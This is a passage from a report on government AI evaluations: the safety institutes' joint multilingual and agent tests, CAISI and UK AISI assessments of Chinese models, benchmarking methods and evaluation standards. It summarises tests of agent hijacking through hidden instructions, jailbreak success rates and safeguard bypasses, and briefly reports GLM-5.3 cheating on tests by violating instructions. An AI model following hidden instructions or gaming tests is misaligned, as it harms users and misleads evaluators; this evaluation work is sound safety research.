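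Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The team gave it solved examples in English for every language, which may explain some of the difference.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise and released the first results around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The main part tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes began with 699 English prompts, including 251 designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions and 148 about privacy. The rest covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, though only part of the set for some languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

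*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. A third model graded the answers, then people who knew the languages graded them again, and the human grade counted where the two differed.

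On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, though the models aren't identified in the results. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, with a gap of at most about 10 to 15 points. The tricks worked best in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

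The choice of grader could matter as much as the choice of language. Human and machine graders disagreed about 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. If all the Japanese disagreements went in the same direction, replacing one grader with the other would change the score by 18.9 points, more than the largest gap between English and another language. Some probably cancelled out, but the most common problem was that the machine grader accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped with the harmful request.

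Canada's work on Cantonese revealed a problem that neither kind of grader could fix. The original benchmark treated help with copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as copyright infringement. The Canadian testers judged the answers under Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything harmful. They recommended choosing tasks for future exercises with local law and culture in mind.

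The second exercise also included a smaller test of hacking. Britain ran Mistral Large on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark, in two languages with ten attempts each, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, also ten times each. This time the members agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

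### The exercise on agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest the Network had run. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts.

In Singapore's part, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but sent the agent to a file or website with hidden malicious instructions, or were vague enough that a careless agent could leak a password. All the tools were simulated. Two other models and human testers graded the agents' work. The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

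These pass rates depend on competence as well as safety. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused it or couldn't use the tools, and such execution failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Incompetence could also make an agent seem safer. On the tasks about leaks, the smaller agent's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

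The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so most of the modest differences between languages could be due to chance. The grading models added more uncertainty. One model's grades differed from the human testers' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The differences were generally most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

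The hacking part is the Network's most systematic attempt to find out why institutes get different scores. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models, which they called E and F, on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from a benchmark called Intercode. They gave each model ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied the settings:

- **Token limit.** Doubling it to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Both models had stopped improving before 1 million.
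- **Instructions.** Asking for more explicit reasoning lowered Model E's success rate on Intercode from 67.5% to 62.0%, but the overall statistical analysis found no significant effect.
- **Tools.** Taking away either the command line or the Python tool had no significant effect overall, partly because the agents found other ways to run the same commands.
- **Temperature.** When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F's barely changed. (The report's closing summary attributes the fall to Model F, but the detailed results show that it was Model E.)

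Faults in the tasks also affected the results. In one task, the agent was told to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of these attempts would have failed anyway, but the scores may underestimate both models.

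The finding on tokens soon became outdated. Seah and colleagues warned that it might not hold for more capable models, and UK AISI later found that higher token limits do change how capable newer models appear. The accompanying advice is still useful: before the main test, testers should try several limits on a comparable model and choose one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping.

### Who took part

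The reports leave some gaps, but together they show a declining American role.

| | Pilot (late 2024) | Languages and hacking (February 2025) | Agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Led** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| **Also ran models** | None named | Australia | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |
| **Also contributed** | Other members, not named | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

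*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists nine participants in the second exercise, not including the United States. Vij and colleagues list the same nine. Both lists describe the language tests, so they are compatible with the Network's own February 2025 report, which credits the United States with input and analysis on the hacking tests. None of the documents gives a reason for the limited American role.

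The United States did not take part in the third exercise, though the testers used a version of Cybench that the American centre had created. Seah and colleagues and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* both name nine participants. Japan AISI refers to ten countries without naming them, which is probably a mistake or a reference to the Network's full membership. The reports again give no reason for the American absence.

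No fourth exercise seems to have followed. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for later published exercises in October 2026 and found none. The members have kept cooperating since the third exercise, holding meetings and issuing guidance, but they have published no new joint test results for well over a year.

### Whether joint tests are worth the trouble

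The case for joint testing is strongest when models are tested in many languages. Few institutes could find enough staff to check answers in Farsi, Telugu, Kiswahili and Korean, and the machine graders were often wrong in the languages where an institute working alone would need them most. Joint testing also lets members divide the work. In the third exercise they translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and none had to handle more than a few languages.

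This division of work has a drawback, according to Adan and colleagues. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, so the others depended on them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the exercise on agents, but Singapore ran them and provided the grading rules. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The reports may be incomplete, and they don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. But a member that only translates and grades learns less about running tests itself, which was one aim of the collaboration.

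The pilot is good evidence that joint testing can make scores comparable. If Singapore had tested alone, it might have reported 89.9% without anyone noticing a problem. Comparing scores is less likely to reveal errors when the partners share all their tasks and software from the start. Three institutes that used the Intercode task with the wrong file name would all have recorded the same undeserved failures, and the matching scores would have seemed to confirm the result. The second exercise was more efficient than the pilot because the members had agreed on the method in advance, but for most languages only Singapore ran the models, so there was no second score to compare. It would probably be better for two teams to test a small sample independently first and agree on common settings only after they have explained the differences in their scores.

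A fair criticism of joint tests is that they are slow. The full report on the language tests appeared in June 2025, four months after the first results. Since the third exercise, AI agents have gone from failing to complete UK AISI's simulated company networks to completing the hardest one in every attempt. Later exercises could reuse the translations, grading guides and software, which should make them faster, but there has been no fourth exercise to show how much time this would save.

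A related complaint is that the exercises used older or open-weight models. Open weights do let every institute run the same model and share what it finds, and some of the results also seem to hold for newer models. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent agents in English and ten other languages. All of them did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points, and the gap did not close as models got larger. The study measured competence rather than safety, so it supports the general concern about languages more than the Network's particular findings. Researchers at Meta carried it out using machine translation with some expert checking, so a single company can do part of this work without a joint effort by ten governments.

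The most serious objection is that joint tests have had little to do with decisions about releasing models. The Network warned against reading the results of the second exercise as a sign that a model was safe or unsafe to release, and the models tested were already public. Supporters can reply that the exercises were meant to improve methods, and that better methods should eventually improve the tests that do inform release decisions. That is plausible, but in the clearest public example of government testers helping a developer fix its safeguards before release, the American and British institutes worked on Anthropic's filters under separate agreements.

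Joint testing would matter more for releases if two institutes gave the same dangerous tasks to the same unreleased model and compared their scores before the launch. The American and British institutes came closest to this in 2024, when both had early access to the same models. They would still have to agree on a common set of tasks, which they don't seem to have done then.

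## Government evaluations of Chinese models

The American centre, CAISI, has published little about American models since 2024 but a good deal about Chinese ones. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study Chinese frontier models, and a March 2026 NIST presentation lists "rapid-fire" evaluation of them among its four kinds of testing. All the Chinese models it has reported on had open weights or were about to have them, so it can usually publish results within weeks of a release.

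### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had set off a rapid rise in the use of Chinese AI. In an evaluation published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared R1 and two newer models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the 19 benchmarks were private and had been built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models tested.

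The security results were worse for DeepSeek. To hijack an agent, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on American frontier models. (The announcement gives only the ratio, so the rates could be 60% and 5%, or 12% and 1%.) R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. In a test of political content, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

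In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The improvement was more than modest on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, where Kimi scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 66.7% for Opus 4. On another hacking benchmark, Cybench, Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics, by 93.1% to 91.8%, a difference of less than one problem in a set of 58.

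CAISI also changed its political test to measure the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so most American users would rarely notice the problem. These scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's from September because CAISI had enlarged the set of questions.

CAISI next tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, on nine benchmarks. Two of them, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, used questions that the developer should not have seen. PortBench is a private test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of abstract puzzles. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The published evaluation contains no security tests and nothing on political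 content.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
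| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Overall capability value** | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

In July, CAISI published a longer report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. The report describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it came out in June. It was roughly level with GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it about six months behind, and with Opus 4.6 in hacking, about four months behind. It was more secure than earlier Chinese models, and no publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits in ten tasks without a malicious framing.

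The American and British institutes then published another joint test, this time of a Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes reported their results a week later, before its weights were public. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also includes ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished once, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

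The institutes did not name those American models or state a lag in months. In UK AISI's earlier tests, Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same network with the same token limit, so Kimi K3 was perhaps about five months behind on this one test.

CAISI's latest public assessment of a Chinese model appears to be its evaluation of GLM-5.3, dated 17 September 2026. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

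### How a score becomes a number of months

To calculate that a Chinese model is eight months behind American models, CAISI combines the model's results on many benchmarks into one capability value. It then finds when American models reached that value and subtracts that date from the Chinese model's release date.

The capability value comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In the version it uses, the one-parameter logistic model, the chance that a model with capability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is:

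*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. For the V4 Pro evaluation, these results covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. CAISI then rescales the values so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

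Here is a small example with invented numbers. A test has 100 tasks of difficulty 600 and 100 of difficulty 1,000. A Chinese model released in April 2026 solves 76 of the easier tasks and 24 of the harder ones. A model with a capability of 800 would have odds of about 3 to 1 on the easier tasks and 1 to 3 on the harder ones, so it would be expected to get exactly these results. The Chinese model's value is therefore 800. Suppose the best American models had these values:

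| American model (illustrative) | Release | Capability value |
|---|---|---|
| A | February 2025 | 650 |
| B | August 2025 | 810 |
| C | February 2026 | 1,000 |

Model B was the first to reach 800, so the lag is eight months. But if the Chinese model had scored 820, Model C would have been the first American model to reach its level, and the lag would have been two months. That 20-point difference is smaller than CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, which is 28 points either way. CAISI reduces this problem by fitting a trend line through the frontier models. A straight line from B to C would reach 820 about ten days after B's release, which leaves the lag at nearly eight months.

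The calculation also discards information, because when all tasks have equal weight, only the number solved affects the capability value. A model that solved 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones would get 800 too, and a model that is good at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same value as one with the opposite profile. Because the method uses release dates, a company that holds back a finished model for three months looks three months slower than it is.

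### Why V4 Pro is two months behind, or eight

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI's scores show how both claims can be honest. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. A tester who used only those five benchmarks would conclude the two models were about equal, but V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, PortBench and the puzzles.

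One possible reason is that V4 Pro had seen some of the public questions, or very similar ones, in training. But that can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. The mathematics sets also leave little room for a better model to score higher, since all three models in the table score above 90% on each. When questions are easy, models released many months apart can have similar scores, so the performance gap of around 3 percent reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) does not necessarily contradict a lag of several months.

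The weights also affect the overall result. For V4 Pro, CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2 alone counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the overall calculation and added ExploitBench. It matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, a model four months newer than GPT-5. Yet GLM-5.2 scored only about 7 points higher than V4 Pro on the shared hacking benchmark, and the two were within about 2 points of each other on the other seven benchmarks used for both. Some of the apparent Chinese progress between the two reports may therefore come from the change in tests.

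A model's score on the same benchmark can differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later. Neither report explains the difference.

Cost comparisons depend even more on the reference model. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. For V4 Pro, it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the two models' costs on tasks they both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% below to 41% above GPT-5.4 mini's.

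UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 instead, because the two performed similarly on its short hacking tasks. On tasks that both always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 on average and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they give very different estimates of how much money DeepSeek saves. Neither includes the cost of failed tasks.

### The British study of open models

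UK AISI published its study in July 2026. It compared open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, although both open models it featured were Chinese and the closed ones it compared them with were American. UK AISI wanted to know how long defenders have to prepare before hacking skills that only closed models have today become available to anyone who can download a model.

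UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

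V4 Pro only partly fits the headline finding. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had come out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of hacking ability at the time, so V4 Pro's gap on the network must have been more than seven months. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such ranges and because a model may stall because it lacks persistence rather than hacking skill.

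| Chinese model | Tester | Tasks | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Its own choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subject areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
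| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four subject areas | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 support the warning, because the model was about two months further behind overall than in hacking. UK AISI also said that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

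### Can a government grade its rival?

Lutnick used the first DeepSeek report to promote American AI. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said in NIST's announcement, and he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He was also in charge of the testers, who were comparing American models with a competitor's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It objected particularly to CAISI's chart for V4 Pro, which shows the United States pulling away, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

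That is a good reason to doubt the widening trend, which depends on a few frontier models and the choice of tests, but a weaker reason to doubt that V4 Pro was behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it published the scores on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

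Some of CAISI's findings also weakened the case for buying American AI, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The later reports are drier and contain no statement by Lutnick. But CAISI still chooses which benchmarks to commit to and which results to publish, so outsiders can't know whether it has completed evaluations that it hasn't published.

Another criticism is that CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers but reached the American models through hosted services. In the safeguard tests, the American models kept their developers' external filters, while GLM-5.2 had none. CAISI acknowledges that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service might have given different results, especially for security and safeguards.

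The comparison is fair for judging what a criminal can do with a downloaded copy, or what an American company gets when it hosts the model itself, but it is unfair to Z.ai as a measure of how safe its online service is. CAISI could have tested both versions, but testing the online service would have meant sending its private questions to a Chinese company's servers. The capability tests of GLM-5.2 did not have this imbalance, because CAISI used American models with those outer filters switched off.

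### What outsiders have confirmed

The best-supported finding is that Chinese models trail by some months in hacking. CAISI and UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks, and both found it comparable to Opus 4.6. The two institutes work closely together, so their results are not fully independent, but Epoch AI, which has no such tie to either government, reached a similar result for the next model, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

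Others have also found weak safeguards. UK AISI found that the open models rarely refused requests, and that V4 Pro's occasional refusals disappeared after a few repeated attempts. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its result is consistent with those of the two institutes.

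A Chinese model came first in at least one outside test. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security had models look for weaknesses it had planted in web applications created for the test, so no model could have learned the answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. The best of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI also found 86%. Each application had 14 weaknesses, so the winning margin was about one weakness per application, and A Security ran each model only three times, inside its own four-agent system. The test provides little evidence about the overall lag, but it shows that American models don't always do better on unseen questions.

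Evaluators may also need to check how a model got a high score. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate tests, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Results from private tests are harder to confirm. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which contributed to the eight-month figure for V4 Pro. The evidence for the 2025 ratios for hijacking and Communist Party narratives still comes mainly from CAISI's own work.

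### The lag as an argument in Washington

Members of Congress are already using these evaluations. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, in which they cited NIST's finding on GLM-5.3. The committees argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as cybersecurity, because Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months older.

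The estimates vary too much for the difference between five months and six to support that conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that the same model is six to seven months behind. A week after the committees' report, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The committees have a better argument about the open weights. They say anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If so, the model could be dangerous even with a one-year lag.

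The lag also affects the debate about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese developers would overtake them. On that reasoning, an estimated lead of eight months would allow a slowdown twice as long as an estimated lead of four.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that fear of losing to China shapes the debate more than benchmarks do, and that people keep describing China as catching up even when evaluations show it months behind. If she is right, more precise evaluations would do little to settle the argument until someone says how many months would be enough.

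## How testing practice becomes an international standard

DeepSeek estimated that one Chinese model was two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI estimated eight, largely because they chose different tests. Common rules for choosing and running tests wouldn't end such disputes, but they would make it easier to see which steps two testers did differently. The Network's members agreed on their first set of rules in July 2026, taking much of the structure from a draft that CAISI had published six months earlier.

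### The American draft

CAISI released the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary advice for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI. It covers only automated tests, of both language models and agents. Its three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, adds that CAISI considers such tests less useful where grading is subjective, conditions keep changing or a human takes part.

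CAISI asked commenters which of its practices were established, which were only emerging, and what was missing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's structure but argues that reliability is missing and that an average score hides how an agent fails.

Suppose two agents each attempt 200 tasks five times and succeed in half of all attempts. The first solves the same 100 tasks every time and never the others. The second has an even chance on every task, so it solves only about six on all five attempts (200 × 0.5⁵). A company could safely give the first agent the 100 tasks it handles well, but it couldn't rely on the second for any of them.

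The number of attempts also affects the margin of error. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is roughly:

σ²(between tasks) ÷ *n* + σ²(within tasks) ÷ *nk*

Extra attempts reduce only the second term. All of the first agent's variance (0.25) lies between tasks, so its standard error stays at 3.5 percentage points however often the tester repeats the test. All of the second agent's variance lies within tasks, so five attempts per task reduce its standard error to 1.6 points. In February 2026 NIST published a separate report, AI 800-3, on statistical models that handle such sources of variation. NIST tested these statistical models on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

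The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. The researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They call their findings preliminary, and the size of the gap may well change with other benchmarks. But the argument for repeated attempts, illustrated by the two imaginary agents, doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

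As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. The Network's July guidance still cites the initial draft. CAISI's newest draft is numbered in a different series, SP 2400, so the final version of AI 800-2 could also appear under a new number. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, which will make it hard for outsiders to tell who asked for which changes.

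### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

CAISI hosted the Network's San Diego meeting, which led to eight points of agreement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. Under these points, testers should state their objective, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check the quality of their results, and report uncertainty. They should also write headline findings that policymakers can understand, and consider other languages and cultures.

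No government gives up much by agreeing to this. The five open questions show better where the difficulties were:

- whether a test should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm
- what testers should do first when money and staff are short
- which information they should share and which they should withhold
- how flexible a common template for reports should be
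- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, rather than the model alone

Singapore, Canada and France have since each published their own paper on a different one of these questions. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, Canada argued for sharing as much as possible while withholding dangerous details, such as biological test questions and jailbreaks. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and France wrote about priorities. The questions about risk models and report templates seem to have no such paper yet.

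The British and American governments described the February agreement very differently. The British government wrote about building trust in AI and helping people adopt it. NIST wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Both governments had agreed to the same eight points, none of which mentions national values.

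### The July guidance, step by step

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers to the American draft about ten times. It takes three of its principles for designing a test (comparability, realism and cost control) from that draft. A fourth American principle, "performance optimization", became the section on capability elicitation. The network's members wrote the guidance for outside testers who use existing benchmarks.

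A bank might ask a tester whether a model could find security flaws in the bank's software. The tester would first write down the purpose of the test, such as helping the bank decide whether to buy the model or estimating what criminals could do with it.

The next step is to define the construct, the ability the test should measure. "Good at security" is too vague to test, but "finds common flaws in web applications" is specific enough, and it leaves out phone apps and office networks. The tester should also measure each part of an ability separately. If one question requires a model to both find a flaw and explain how to repair it, a model that finds every flaw but explains repairs badly will look worse at finding flaws than it is.

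A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. NIST warns that people often claim a model is good at mathematical reasoning when a benchmark has measured only its accuracy on mathematics problems. For the bank, a multiple-choice quiz on security terms would be easy to grade but would reveal little about whether the model can find flaws in code. The Network warns more generally that testers who want to automate grading may end up measuring whatever a machine can score easily.

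The tester can now survey the public benchmarks. If most leading models score above 95% on a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is better. The tester should read some of the questions, check how they are graded, look for a human score to compare with, and consider whether the model could have seen the answers in training. Keeping the questions private reduces that last risk but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Scale AI, for example, told FedScoop that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of its private chemistry questions correctly. It also said that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

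### Comparing answers and comparing prompts

The most useful rule in the Network's guidance is about making results comparable across models. Testers should always grade every model the same way, but they need to keep prompts and settings the same only if they want to know how models respond to identical instructions. To find the best each model can do, they may write a different prompt for each.

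Under this rule, the different ways of extracting answers in the Network's pilot would count as an error. The rule would allow the American team's extra work on its reading-test instructions, as long as each team stated what it was trying to measure.

The rule still leaves room for abuse because the guidance doesn't call for equal effort on each model. A tester who spends two weeks on prompts for one model and an afternoon on prompts for its rival can report that each had a suitable prompt. Under the guidance, testers should record every change and its effect, so a reader with access to those records could notice the imbalance.

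Keeping only 20–30% of the questions for the reported score, as the guidance advises, makes that score less precise. With a set of 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60. For a model that gets 70% right, the margin of error then grows from about 6 percentage points either way to between 12 and 14. But a footnote in the guidance says that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages, which is the better rule for small benchmarks.

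### Keeping records and finding faults

Once the test is designed, the tester should start with small runs and check the results before paying for a full one. The Network advises testers to keep complete logs of what the model received and produced, and to record the model's version, the company that served it and the exact version of the test code. If a language model did the grading, its logs should be kept too. Without these records, a second tester who gets a different score a year later can't tell whether the model or the test changed.

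Testers debug an evaluation by reading its logs, especially those of failed attempts. A model may score low because it misread the instructions, gave the right answer in the wrong format or quietly refused. Scores can also be low because some providers compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in, so the tester may be grading a weaker version than the developer released.

To catch this, the guidance recommends comparing early results with the developer's own published scores and investigating any large difference. CAISI did this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison is sensible, but testers are likely to look harder for errors when their score is lower than the company's than when it is higher. Over many tests, that would pull independent results towards the companies' claims. Testers can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand how large a difference,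 in either direction, will trigger a check.

### What the members left for later

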